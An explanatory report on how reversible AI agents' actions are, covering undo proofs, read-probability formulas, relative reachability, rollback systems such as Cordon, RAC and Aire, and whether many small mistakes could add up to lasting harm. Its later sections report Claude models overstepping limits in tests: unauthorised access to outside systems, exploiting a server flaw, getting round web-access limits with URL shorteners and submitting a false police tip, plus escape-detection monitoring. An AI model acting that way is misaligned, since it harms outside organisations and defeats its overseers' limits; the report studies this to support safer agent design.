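Reversibility can be partly judged before anyone uses the tool. In *Compensation methods to support generic graph editing*, Even and Spelt used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify undo functions for a shared document editor. They aimed to prove that, for every possible state of the database, running an action and then immediately running its undo restores that state.

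Such proofs can catch mistakes. For example, one function adds a link to a document, and its undo removes the link. If the link was already there, the function adds nothing, and an undo that always removes the link would delete one that somebody else had created. Even and Spelt's version therefore records whether it changed anything, and the supplier's flag needs the same precaution. If the supplier was already inactive at 9:00, "undoing" the agent's call by activating the supplier would create a new error, so unsetting a flag does not always exactly reverse setting it.

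The proof covers an undo that runs immediately after the original action. If other operations run in between, the guarantee holds only if they are independent of that action. Even and Spelt also exclude input and output from compensation, because these involve the outside world. A developer can thus prove that reactivating a supplier restores the record, which is useful, but the proof would be equally valid in the early and the late world.

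### How reversibility decays with time

An agent that cannot know whether somebody will read a record might still estimate the chance. Suppose that people and programs read the supplier list at random moments, at an average rate of λ per hour. To find the chance that nobody reads it within *t* hours, divide the time into *n* short intervals. In each interval, the chance of no read is about 1 − λ*t*/*n*, so for all of them together it is

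(1 − λ*t*/*n*)ⁿ

As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−λ*t*). The chance of at least one read before the undo is therefore

1 − e^(−λ*t*)

The chance that someone reads the result before the action is undone follows the same formula as the chance of an intervening edit, but on most systems people read far more often than they write. With six reads per hour, the chance of a read is about 10% after one minute and 63% after ten. To keep it below 5%, somebody would have to undo the action within 31 seconds.

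Scheduled programs behave differently. If a job reads the list every ten minutes and the agent doesn't know when it last ran, the chance grows in a straight line until it reaches certainty:

| Undo delay | Random reads, six per hour | One job every ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10% | 10% |
| 5 minutes | 39% | 50% |
| 10 minutes | 63% | 100% |
| 30 minutes | 95% | 100% |

Not every read leads to a lasting effect. If one random read in ten does, the rate of such reads falls to 0.6 per hour, and the chance of at least one lasting effect is 10% after ten minutes and 45% after an hour.

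The undo delay is also uncertain. If the time until somebody corrects the mistake is random as well, with corrections arriving at a rate of μ per hour, the chance that a read comes first is

λ / (λ + μ)

With an average delay of ten minutes, μ is 6, and the chance is 50%. Halving the average delay would reduce it to 33%.

The formulas are accurate only if the value of λ is. When several independent readers use a record, their rates add up, so leaving one out makes an action look safer than it is. An agent that knew of only two reads per hour when there were six would put the chance of a read within ten minutes at 28% instead of 63%. Reads also tend to come in bursts, for instance when staff arrive in the morning. A system could measure its past reads and give the agent a better estimate, but this would still be an average over many mornings, and it may not match the particular morning that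 the employee at 9:30 faces.

### Counting what remains reachable

A different approach, called relative reachability, measures how many options an action closes off. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind proposed it in 2018 to train agents to avoid unnecessary side effects. In one standard test, an agent in a small grid world can reach its goal faster by pushing a box into a corner. It cannot pull the box out again, so a good agent takes a longer route and leaves the box where somebody can still move it.

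The measure compares the actual state *x* with a baseline *b*, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

penalty = (1/*N*) × sum over all states *s* of max(*R*(*b*, *s*) − *R*(*x*, *s*), 0)

*N* is the number of possible states, and *R*(*x*, *s*) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from *x* to *s*. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 otherwise. The penalty is then the share of states that were reachable from the baseline and no longer are. In a graded version, a state one step away might score 0.9 and a state five steps away 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so an action that makes something harder to restore also adds a small penalty.

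Unlike a plain "reversible" or "irreversible" label, this approach distinguishes small losses from large ones. Because it compares outcomes with inaction, it also doesn't penalise the agent for irreversible events that would have happened anyway. But this baseline can lead an agent to undo its own work. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt might then put the vase back on the belt, because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing. A later version avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

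The measure is hard to apply to the last seat on the flight because the result depends on Nadia. Suppose there are three possible states: the seat is free, the agent's booking holds it, or Nadia has it. If the agent had done nothing, Nadia would have the seat and the agent could not take it from her, so that is the only state reachable from the baseline. After the mistaken booking and the cancellation, the seat is free and the agent could book it again, but "Nadia has it" is reachable only if she would come back. The penalty is 0 if she would and 1/3 if she has left for good.

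To compute the penalty, the agent therefore needs to predict what Nadia will do, and the two-worlds argument applies to that prediction too. In a realistic model with a million states, losing this state would also add only a millionth to the penalty, because the basic formula weights all states equally, which Nadia would not do.

Another problem is that *R* measures only what the agent can bring about. Suppose the agent has permission to put names on the passenger list. It can then at any time reach the state in which Nadia has the seat, so the penalty falls to 0, even if she is already on the train and doesn't want to fly. At 9:05 she lost the chance to choose the flight for herself, which is different from somebody else being able to assign her a seat. A better measure would have to include what other people can still do, which would require some information about what they want.

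### Does every action leave a trace?

One might object that this standard is impossible to meet, because every action leaves some trace, such as a line in a log or a slightly warmer processor. If any trace made an action irreversible, no action would be reversible and the word would be useless.

The objection is right about traces, and the formal theories already allow for it. In Colombo and Pace's example of a database index, deleting an entry perfectly compensates for inserting it if only the entries are considered, but the bits on the disk will probably differ from before. Zhai and colleagues similarly leave out the time and computing power an agent has used, which nobody can recover. Whether an action is reversible always depends on how the world is described, so people have to choose a description that includes what they care about.

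Under the standard of sound compensation, a trace matters if it changes the outcome for somebody who depends on the action. A log entry that nobody reads can be ignored, but the same entry matters if a security program counts deactivations and locks the account after the third. The agent may be unable to tell these cases apart, because whether a trace is trivial can depend on facts it can't access.

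The manufacturer paid $1,000 too much in the early world, and any sensible description of its affairs would include that, so the two-worlds argument does not rely on trivial traces.

### Are cautious rules enough?

Another objection is that even if an agent cannot always tell whether an action is reversible, it should treat the action as irreversible and ask a person first, unless it can prove that nobody else will see the result.

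Such a rule can avoid calling an irreversible action reversible. The two-worlds argument allows this, since a rule that always answers "irreversible" makes no mistake in the early world. In the late world, however, it makes the agent ask a needless question. If an agent makes 2,000 changes a week and 20 of them would have lasting effects, asking about every change means 1,980 unnecessary questions. People who have to answer that many questions are likely to stop reading them.

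A company could ask only when it is worth the cost. Let *m* be the chance that an action is a mistake, *p* the chance that somebody acts on it before the undo, *L* the resulting loss and *c* the cost of asking. If the person always catches the mistake, asking pays when

*m* × *p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose one action in 100 is a mistake, the loss is $1,000 and a question costs $5 of an employee's time. Asking then saves money on average if *p*, the chance that a mistake causes the loss before it is undone, is above 50%. If people read the result at random times, on average six times per hour, and any read would cause the loss, *p* passes 50% when the undo takes more than about seven minutes. This is a reasonable way to decide, but the agent cannot work out *p* from the call alone, because it depends on other people's reading habits and on how quickly somebody notices the mistake.

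A loss can also occur even when an agent is cautious about its own action. Both storage agents followed a cautious rule, which was to delete a backup only if another copy existed. A stricter rule against deleting any backup would have saved the files, but it would also have prevented both agents from doing their jobs.

Waiting is not always the cautious choice either. Suppose the 9:00 message was genuine and warned that a fraudster had taken over the supplier's bank account. An agent that waits for approval until 9:30 leaves the supplier active until then. This does no harm if the ordering job runs after the supplier is deactivated, but if the job runs at 9:15, it sends $3,000 to the fraudster. The agent would need to know when the job runs to decide whether acting or waiting was safer.

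## Which designs keep an action undoable?

An agent often can't tell whether somebody will act on a change before it is undone, but its developers can make that less likely or less harmful. They can hold the change until somebody has checked it, prepare a compensating step in advance, or keep a way to reach downstream consumers afterwards. Selective undo and effect logs also help, but they don't reverse what a consumer has already done in response to the change.

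### Holding effects back

Gmail's "undo send" works because Gmail holds the email briefly before sending it, so the user can cancel it before it reaches anyone. The calendar undo would also have worked if the calendar had held the client's notice for half an hour, because the worker spotted the mistake after 19 minutes.

A longer hold catches more mistakes but also delays every correct message. Suppose people notice mistakes at random times, after ten minutes on average. By the same formula as for random reads, a 30-second hold like Gmail's then catches 5% of them, a ten-minute hold 63% and a half-hour hold 95%. If an agent sends 1,000 messages a day and ten are wrong, a ten-minute hold stops about six of the wrong ones and delays the 990 correct ones by a total of 165 hours. A ten-minute delay hardly matters for a newsletter, but it could make a login code useless or a fraud warning too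 late.

Staging also causes trouble when the agent needs a reply to continue. An agent can't add luggage to a flight booking that is still waiting for release, because the airline hasn't issued a booking number. Meanwhile, another customer may take the last seat.

### Cordon: checking a whole task before release

A fixed delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the delay with an automatic check of everything the agent did during a task. In the paper's main example, an agent investigates an outage. It reads log files that contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note and drafts a message to the engineers on call. Each step looks routine, but the summary may have carried the key into the message. A filter that checks only the message could miss the key if the agent has reworded or encoded it.

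Their system, also called Cordon, sits between the agent and its tools and works in three steps:

1. **Prepare.** Cordon makes file changes in a private copy that the agent can read but others can't. It puts messages and other outside effects in an outbox, and records which results the agent used to produce which others.
2. **Validate.** It checks the changes, the outbox and the recorded connections together.
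3. **Commit or abort.** If the task passes, Cordon copies the changes to the real files and releases the approved effects. Otherwise it discards both.

The commit rule is

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

Cordon may commit a task *T* only if three conditions hold. The task must be valid under the current constraints *C*, which are the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy. All of its outside effects *E* must still be in the outbox. Cordon must also still be able to restore whatever the task wrote (*W*) or deleted (*D*). In the outage example, the first condition fails because the records connect the secret log to the summary and the summary to the message.

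The rule protects an effect only until its release. Cordon treats a released message as something to audit or compensate for. If Cordon crashes during a release, it doesn't resend the message unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each contained a risk, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files at once. An unprotected agent carried out the risky action in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only afterwards, while Cordon stopped all 45. But the researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk Cordon's rules cover, so the perfect score doesn't mean it would catch every mistake. Most of the rules concern secrets, untrusted inputs, permissions and record-keeping. An agent that had full permission and moved a meeting to the wrong day might break none of them. If so,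 Cordon would release the notice of the change.

The rollback tests used five scripted failures and 15 trials. Cordon's rollback took a median of 4 milliseconds, left no differences in the files and let the task continue every time. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences, and the task could not continue in any trial. A more thorough Git clean-up worked in 12 trials but failed when the agent had changed a file's permissions.

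The time Cordon added depended mostly on approvals. The average workflow took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with it when an approver accepted every risky step. Waiting for approval took about 12 of those seconds, and a real manager in a meeting would take much longer. When the approver rejected the risky steps, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because tasks ended early. On samples of two standard benchmarks, agents completed ordinary tasks about as often with Cordon as without it. The tests did not measure how delays affect people waiting for a message.

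Cordon can hold back only effects that pass through it. If an agent uses an unsupported plugin, Cordon either blocks the call or records that it could not control the call.

### Preparing the compensation in advance

Some tasks, such as booking a trip whose hotel dates depend on a confirmed flight, can't wait for a final check. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to such tasks. If a flight reservation fails, for example, the system cancels the related hotel and train bookings. It also records which operations depend on which, and uses separate agents to check the work because language models often miss their own errors.

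A successful compensation can return only the systems involved to their original state, though Chang and Geng describe it as a return to the original state without that limit. If the agent held the last hotel room for ten minutes, another guest may have gone elsewhere, just as Nadia took the train.

A design also needs a way to choose the compensating step. SagaLLM uses a language model for this. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* lets the agent's developer list pairs such as "book flight" and "cancel flight". A tool's maker can also name its compensating tool in the tool's MCP description, so that every agent can use the same pair. If neither has done so, RAC uses a language model too, as it did in most of its tests.

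RAC logs each tool call before running it. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the problem looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the job. If that fails too, it compensates for all the completed calls in reverse order and tells the agent what happened.

This can go wrong in several ways:

- The model may choose the wrong compensating tool or give it the wrong booking number.
- If RAC finds no compensation, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. The paper's reason is that an agent shouldn't stop with an error because a command like "print" has no opposite. But the same rule would treat a sent email as harmless.
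- The compensation may fail. According to the published pseudocode, RAC then stops and reports an error, which leaves any earlier steps in place.
- RAC starts only when it detects an error. An agent that successfully books the wrong flight may not trigger it at all.

The paper compares RAC with SagaLLM and with two ordinary LangGraph agents, one of which had instructions for recovering from failures. SagaLLM's published code did not work for the researchers, so they tested a version they had modified themselves. Each system had three attempts at tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention:

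| Task | Ordinary agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine fails temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A machine fails permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight task is the best test of undo, because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings. RAC recorded 15 compensations in this task, although two cancellations would have been enough. Its two successes came with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it failed all three attempts with GPT-5.4, which the researchers chose for its stronger reasoning. Three attempts are too few to rank the systems, but they show that a stronger model doesn't guarantee better recovery.

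Unnecessary compensation can itself do harm. In an extra test of the permanent failure, run without the usual limits, SagaLLM kept making new plans and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. These waste only computing time in a simulation, but with a real airline each one could lead to a cancellation fee and a confusing email to a passenger.

The evaluation also used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. On its telecom tasks, SagaLLM had a success rate of 100% and RAC 99%. But handing the customer over to a person can also count as success, and SagaLLM fully completed only 2% of the tasks, compared with 99% for RAC. RAC used about 3.6 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the ordinary agent on these tasks. None of the reported measures counts what other people or programs did before the compensation ran.

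### Reaching consumers afterwards

Correcting a change that has already spread starts with finding out who received it. If the online shop had logged every program that read the helmet's status between 14:00 and 14:20, it could have contacted the customer-service agent, but not the customer whom the agent told to stop wearing the helmet.

Agents' own notes need similar records. *Always-On Agents* describes a design that withdraws everything derived from a deleted memory and adds replacements only if they pass a check. The design requires a record of which notes came from which, and agents often lose that record when they summarise.

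Once the sender has a list of consumers, it can send them a recall notice. The AT Protocol, which the social network Bluesky uses, lets other services keep copies of people's posts. According to its documentation, these services should carry out deletions within seconds or minutes, and should avoid publishing bulk copies as fixed archives, which would not pick up later deletions. The protocol can't enforce this, however, and a service that ignores the notice will still have the post.

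A notice may also have to pass through several services. In *AT Sync* (2026), a draft specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), each service passes changes in an account's status to the next, but a service in the middle can override the status it receives. If that service has independently taken an account down, restoring the account at the source might not restore it for services further along.

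An expiry time can correct copies that the sender doesn't know about, because each consumer has to discard its copy after a set time and fetch a new one. The shop's website showed the recall until 15:01, 41 minutes after the correction. If its copies had expired after five minutes, the last wrong copy would have been gone by 14:25. Shorter expiry times increase traffic, since 1,000 caches send 12,000 requests an hour if they refresh every five minutes, compared with 1,000 if they refresh hourly.

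Short expiry times also make services more dependent on their source. The IETF draft recommends that a service that loses contact with its source keep the last reported account status for a while, so that a brief outage doesn't make accounts disappear, but this would also keep a wrong status in place for longer. An expiry date also wouldn't have reinstated the 40 cancelled helmet orders or unsent the 600 safety warnings.

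### Aire: sending the repair itself

*Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) describes Aire, a system that aims for counterfactual undo and sends other services a repair instead of only a notice. Aire is meant mainly for recovering from attacks, but it also handles mistakes by users and administrators, so it could in principle cancel an agent's mistaken request.

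Each participating service runs Aire, which logs requests, replies and database changes and gives every message an identifier. When an administrator marks a request as bad, Aire does the following:

1. It restores the database rows that the request changed.
2. It reruns later requests that depended on those rows, leaving out the bad one.
3. If the rerun produces different messages to other services, it sends those services repairs.

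A repair can replace or delete an earlier request, add a missing one, or replace a reply. The service that receives the repair then goes through the same steps, so the repair follows the path of the original mistake.

Ordering the affected messages by time shows why this process eventually finishes. The first is the bad request, and removing it corrects every service's history up to that moment. The sender of the next affected message now has only correct inputs up to the time it sent that message, so a rerun produces the correct message. Sending the correct message as a repair corrects the history up to the next affected message, and so on until the present.

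The argument assumes that every service takes part and that rerunning a request with the same inputs gives the same result. Aire meets the second assumption for ordinary software by recording anything random and replaying it. The argument would be weaker if one of the services were an agent, because a language model may respond differently to the same input each time it runs.

In the main test, an administrator accidentally turned on an unsafe setting in a login service. An attacker used the setting to sign up for a question-and-answer forum as someone else and post a question containing code, which the forum copied to a code-sharing site. A user downloaded the code, and the forum included the question in its daily email.

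When the administrator cancelled the setting change, the repair spread from the login service to the forum and then to the code-sharing site. It removed the attacker's sign-up, post and code, and kept the legitimate users' posts. The email had already gone out, so Aire could only give the forum's administrator a corrected version. The person who had downloaded the code received a notification.

The forum had to rerun only 105 of its 2,196 requests, which took 84 seconds. The Aire prototype stops normal service during a repair. Running Aire continuously is a greater burden than the repair, because it reduced the number of requests the forum could handle by 19% to 30% and produced 8 to 12 gigabytes of logs a day under full load.

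### Why downstream repair needs cooperation

Aire can repair a service only if that service runs Aire, still has its logs and accepts the repair. Each service must be able to refuse, or an attacker could use false repairs to rewrite other companies' records.

The services can make their repairs at different times. When Chandra and colleagues took the code-sharing site offline, the login service and the forum repaired themselves immediately, and the site did so when it came back online. In another test, the repair lacked valid login credentials for one service, so it waited until the user renewed them. If a service never comes back or has deleted the relevant logs, Aire can only notify an administrator.

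Adapting each existing application took fewer than 100 lines of code, so programming is probably not the main obstacle. A company also needs a reason to accept the repair. In the supplier example, the rival earned $4,000 from its order, so it would have little reason to let the manufacturer's software delete that order.

Even with full cooperation, Aire can undo unauthorised changes but not the damage from leaked information. Chandra and colleagues suggest Aire could help an administrator find leaks by listing confidential data that somebody read in the original history but not in the repaired one.

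### How often does agent research include rollback?

Aire is more than a decade old, but research on AI agents has only recently turned to recovery. *Always-On Agents* surveys 435 works, of which 27 (6%) have a rollback mechanism and 62% deal with retrieving stored information. None of the works from before 2025 had rollback, but 9.5% of those from 2026 did.

Even the count of 27 overstates how many can deal with outside effects, because it combines restoring an agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished task and undoing outside actions, such as a payment. The survey describes undoing outside actions as rarer still, but doesn't give a separate number. The exact total is also uncertain. When two people independently classified a sample of 236 works, at least one of them found rollback in 19, but they agreed on only 11.

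The survey found no work that reported how often recovery succeeds, or what resources it takes, after an agent's stored information has gone wrong. Cordon's rollback tests come close, but they cover only five scripted failures in local files.

### What each design leaves behind

Developers can combine these designs, for example by holding emails for ten minutes and preparing cancellations for bookings that can't wait. The last column applies each design to the client's train ticket, bought ten minutes before the worker pressed undo.

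| Design | Residue it reduces | Residue it leaves | Would it have prevented the wasted ticket? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding effects back | Anything others would have done before somebody caught the mistake | Effects of mistakes that nobody catches in time, and harm to people who needed the result sooner | Yes, if the calendar had held the notice until after 9:20 |
| Prepared compensation | Bookings, payments and records left by a failed task | What people learned or did in the meantime, and the compensation's own fees and messages | No |
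| Read records and recall notices | Wrong copies and false beliefs among known consumers who cooperate | Actions taken before the notice, and consumers missing from the records | No, the notice would have come too late |
| Expiry dates | Wrong copies, including ones the sender doesn't know about | Anything done with a copy before it expired | No |
| Aire | Wrong records in participating services, including further changes based on them | Effects in other services, physical events and what people have read | Only if the client's software and the railway both ran Aire and the railway accepted the repair |

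## Could many undoable actions add up to an accident that cannot be undone?

A wrong price or a mistaken booking harms a few people, and somebody can usually repair most of the damage. But a company with many agents might see such mistakes every day. If they happen faster than people can repair them, some will go unrepaired until it is too late to fix them. The company could then suffer a large permanent loss from mistakes that were all small and reversible when the agents made them. This could happen even with no attacker and no agent seeking power.

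The argument has five steps:

1. People review an action less carefully if a label tells them it can be undone.
2. Agents take a great many of these actions.
3. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.
4. People notice the mistakes late.
5. Repairs compete for the same few staff.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that some risks from groups of agents come from the agents' incompetence or vulnerabilities, whatever their goals. They also warn that errors acceptable in isolation could compound when many agents interact.

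### Less review and more actions

Some evidence suggests that the option to undo reduces review. Cline's documentation says that checkpoints free users from carefully reviewing every change, and Waghmare and Sufi suggest letting an agent take restorable actions first and notify the user afterwards. Both are advice, so the claim that people actually check less carefully when they see a "reversible" label is still a plausible extrapolation.

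It is easier to show that agents take many actions. Wu and colleagues note that Tata Steel reports deploying over 300 specialised agents and that the IT company Cognizant has at least 200 agents serving 350,000 employees.

### Why copies of one model matter

A company can train a model once and run millions of copies. Hammond and colleagues therefore list "homogeneity and correlated failures" among the risks of networks of agents.

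Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each have a 1% chance of making a particular mistake each day. If the mistakes are independent, about ten copies will make it on a typical day, and more than 25 almost never will. If all the copies always behave alike, none will make it on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 will make it on the other day. The average is ten mistakes a day either way, but a repair team that can handle 25 a day would be overwhelmed by 1,000.

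Real agents fall between these extremes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Copies that always behaved alike would have done this in either none of the runs or all 43. But if a situation leads a copy to act this way about a fifth of the time, about 200 of 1,000 copies that meet it at once will do so. The rate in this exercise doesn't apply to office work, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards.

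Different models can also fail together when they work in the same faulty environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in tests built by one outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet.

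### How late do people notice?

Late detection is the best-supported part of the argument. Anthropic disclosed three of those four incidents in July 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that none of the affected organisations had noticed the intrusions before Anthropic told them. In one incident, a software package was online for only about an hour but ended up on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, through which Claude obtained and used the company's credentials, and taking the package down could not reverse this.

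The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did, but missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these tests while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

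When Claude is used to look for Claude's mistakes, it may miss some if copies of a model share blind spots. The search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but this can't show how many unknown ones it missed.

In October 2026 Anthropic described other cases from its evaluations and internal use, some on US government agency websites. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used URL shorteners to get around limits on its web access. It had also submitted sensitive forms, including the false murder tip that the Philadelphia police learned of 81 days later. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than the earlier intrusions.

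Even so, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring reliably caught such behaviour, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo also notes that Anthropic did not disclose how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it reviewed. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how often Claude does such things.

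These cases support the claim about late detection better than they support the rest of the argument. Many happened in tests, and nobody would call breaking into a server reversible. They are also a biased sample, because people rarely publish reports of mistakes they catch within a minute and can't report mistakes they never catch.

Businesses report much shorter delays. In a survey covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, 32.2% of respondents said they had automatic controls that could catch and stop an agent within minutes if it overstepped its task, while 54.5% needed hours. But the online shop's recall mistake led to 600 false safety warnings in only 15 minutes.

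### A hypothetical backlog

There is little direct evidence that repairs compete for staff. After its incidents, Anthropic paused some training and reassigned teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous roles, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A few incidents can therefore take people away from other work. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could become a lasting problem.

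Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 changes a day and 0.5% of them are wrong, which means 50 mistakes a day. Five employees each spend six hours a day on repairs. A repair takes half an hour, so together they can handle 60 mistakes a day. A backlog grows when

*N* × *e* × *h* > *C*

where *N* is the number of changes per day, *e* is the share that are wrong, *h* is the number of hours per repair and *C* is the number of staff hours available per day. Here the left side is 25 hours and the right side is 30, so the team keeps up.

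Then a faulty model update makes every copy more error-prone, and there are 500 mistakes in one day. The company fixes the update overnight. But old mistakes take longer to repair, because people and programs have already acted on them. Suppose a mistake more than five days old takes 45 minutes, so the team can repair only 40 of these a day. If the team always repairs the oldest mistakes first and everybody works every day, the backlog develops like this:

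| Day | New mistakes | Repaired | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (faulty update) | 500 | 60 | 440 |
| 1 | 50 | 60 | 430 |
| 5 | 50 | 60 | 390 |
| 6 | 50 | 40 | 400 |
| 30 | 50 | 40 | 640 |
| 86 | 50 | 40 | 1,200 |

For five days the team seems to be recovering. On day 6 it starts on mistakes that are more than five days old. From then on it falls further behind, even though the error rate has been normal since day 1. As in a retry storm, the problem continues after its cause has ended. By day 86, a new mistake waits 30 days for repair. If the company deletes old versions of its records after 30 days, the team will reach later mistakes after the versions needed to undo them are gone.

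Late detection can have the same effect without a faulty update. If the company always took a week to notice a mistake, every repair would take 45 minutes. Repairs would then take 37.5 hours of work a day, and the team has only 30 hours available.

If the company paused its agents from day 6, however, the team would clear the backlog in about ten days. Two more employees would also be enough to shrink it. Repairing the newest mistakes first would stop the backlog from growing, but about 220 of the mistakes from day 0 would still be unrepaired when their old versions expired.

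Even if the company did nothing, permanent damage would build up slowly, at roughly ten unrepaired mistakes a day. A large accident would require mistakes that damage something many people depend on, such as medical records, or the same faulty update hitting many companies at once. The step to a large accident is extrapolation, because there is no well-documented case of agents' small mistakes building up into one.

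### The survey in which 79% had reversed an agent's action

*The Kore.ai Agent Productivity Index 2026* (2026) found that 79% of the 408 IT and engineering leaders surveyed, all at US companies that use agents, had reversed an agent's action. This widely quoted figure, which Wu and colleagues cite, might suggest that companies already do a lot of repair work. Kore.ai, which sells software for building and governing agents, commissioned the survey from the research firm Propeller Insights.

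Kore.ai has published two descriptions of its 79% figure. Its press release, *New Kore.ai Survey* (2026), gives it as the share of respondents who have had to reverse an agent's action, while the report's web page gives it as the share of agents' consequential actions that required manual reversal. The press release is almost certainly right, since a note on the web page describes the percentages as shares of respondents.

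The press release also describes companies with 2,000 or more employees, while the web page gives a range of 1,001 to 5,000. The press release gives a margin of error of 3 percentage points, but for a random sample of 408 people it would be about 5.

Even the correct version doesn't measure how often agents make mistakes, because a company that has reversed one action in a million counts the same as one that has reversed half of them. Some other answers are more relevant to a backlog. Of the organisations that had reversed an action, 93% called the reversal costly and disruptive. 70% had been unable to tell which of several agents had caused a failure, which makes any repair slower. According to the press release, 40% had seen one agent's failure spread across several systems. Kore.ai benefits if companies worry about such problems. None of the published results show how many mistakes were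 still waiting for repair.

### The case for resilience

The recorded damage has mostly been limited so far. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found only four serious incidents, and it judged the impact of the October cases to be minimal. In Kore.ai's survey, 70% of respondents said they fully recovered from an agent failure within four hours, and only 7% needed more than a day. In the survey reported by Infosecurity Magazine, 35.6% of respondents had caught a near-miss before it did material harm.

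Institutions also have long experience handling errors. Banks refund payments, shops take back goods and accountants correct their books with new entries. These remedies don't restore the world to what it would have been without the error, but they usually keep the harm bearable. A society can therefore tolerate many lasting effects, as long as the losses are small and somebody compensates the people affected.

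Organisations can also change what they do after a small incident, before a large one happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Three-quarters of large enterprises in a survey by the communications company Sinch had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent, according to Customer Experience Dive. The share was 81% among those with mature governance, possibly because they monitor their agents more closely. If so, many shutdowns are a sign that oversight works.

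In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan made a broader case for resilience in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to become much more capable, but think its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. If they are right, companies may have time to improve their repair processes before handing over most of their work to agents. But Kapoor and colleagues do not take this for granted, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

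The backlog calculation partly supports them, because it produces permanent losses only if the company keeps its agents running for weeks while the backlog grows. A sensible manager would notice and pause the agents. But pausing is easier for some organisations than others. Anthropic could cut off internet access for its tests without interrupting anyone's wages or medical appointments. A company that has replaced its payroll staff with agents might have nobody to do the work during a ten-day pause, and its competitors might have the same problem if they all use the same model.

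Current evidence suggests that damaging but recoverable incidents are more likely than one large irreversible accident. But that evidence comes mostly from a period when many companies were still trying agents out and people could take the work back, so it is a weaker guide to what would happen if people could no longer take over.

### What would count as evidence?

Companies could test whether mistakes accumulate by tracking in their own records how many changes per 1,000 are mistakes, how long each mistake goes unnoticed, how long it takes to repair and how many mistakes are waiting for repair. If the number waiting kept rising while the error rate stayed the same, the case for accumulation would be stronger, especially if the backups needed to repair some mistakes were gone before the repairs were made. There would be a stronger case for resilience if companies used ten times as many agents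 and the number waiting hardly changed.

A faulty update to a widely used model would be a more revealing test of resilience. If the affected companies paused their agents, finished the repairs within days and started again, that would be strong evidence for resilience. If they relied on the agents too much to pause them, or needed the same outside experts at once, that would be evidence against it.

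A year without a large accident would be only weak evidence for either side. Long quiet periods are normal when copies of a model make the same mistakes. For example, the 1,000 copies that always behaved alike made no mistakes on 99 days out of 100.
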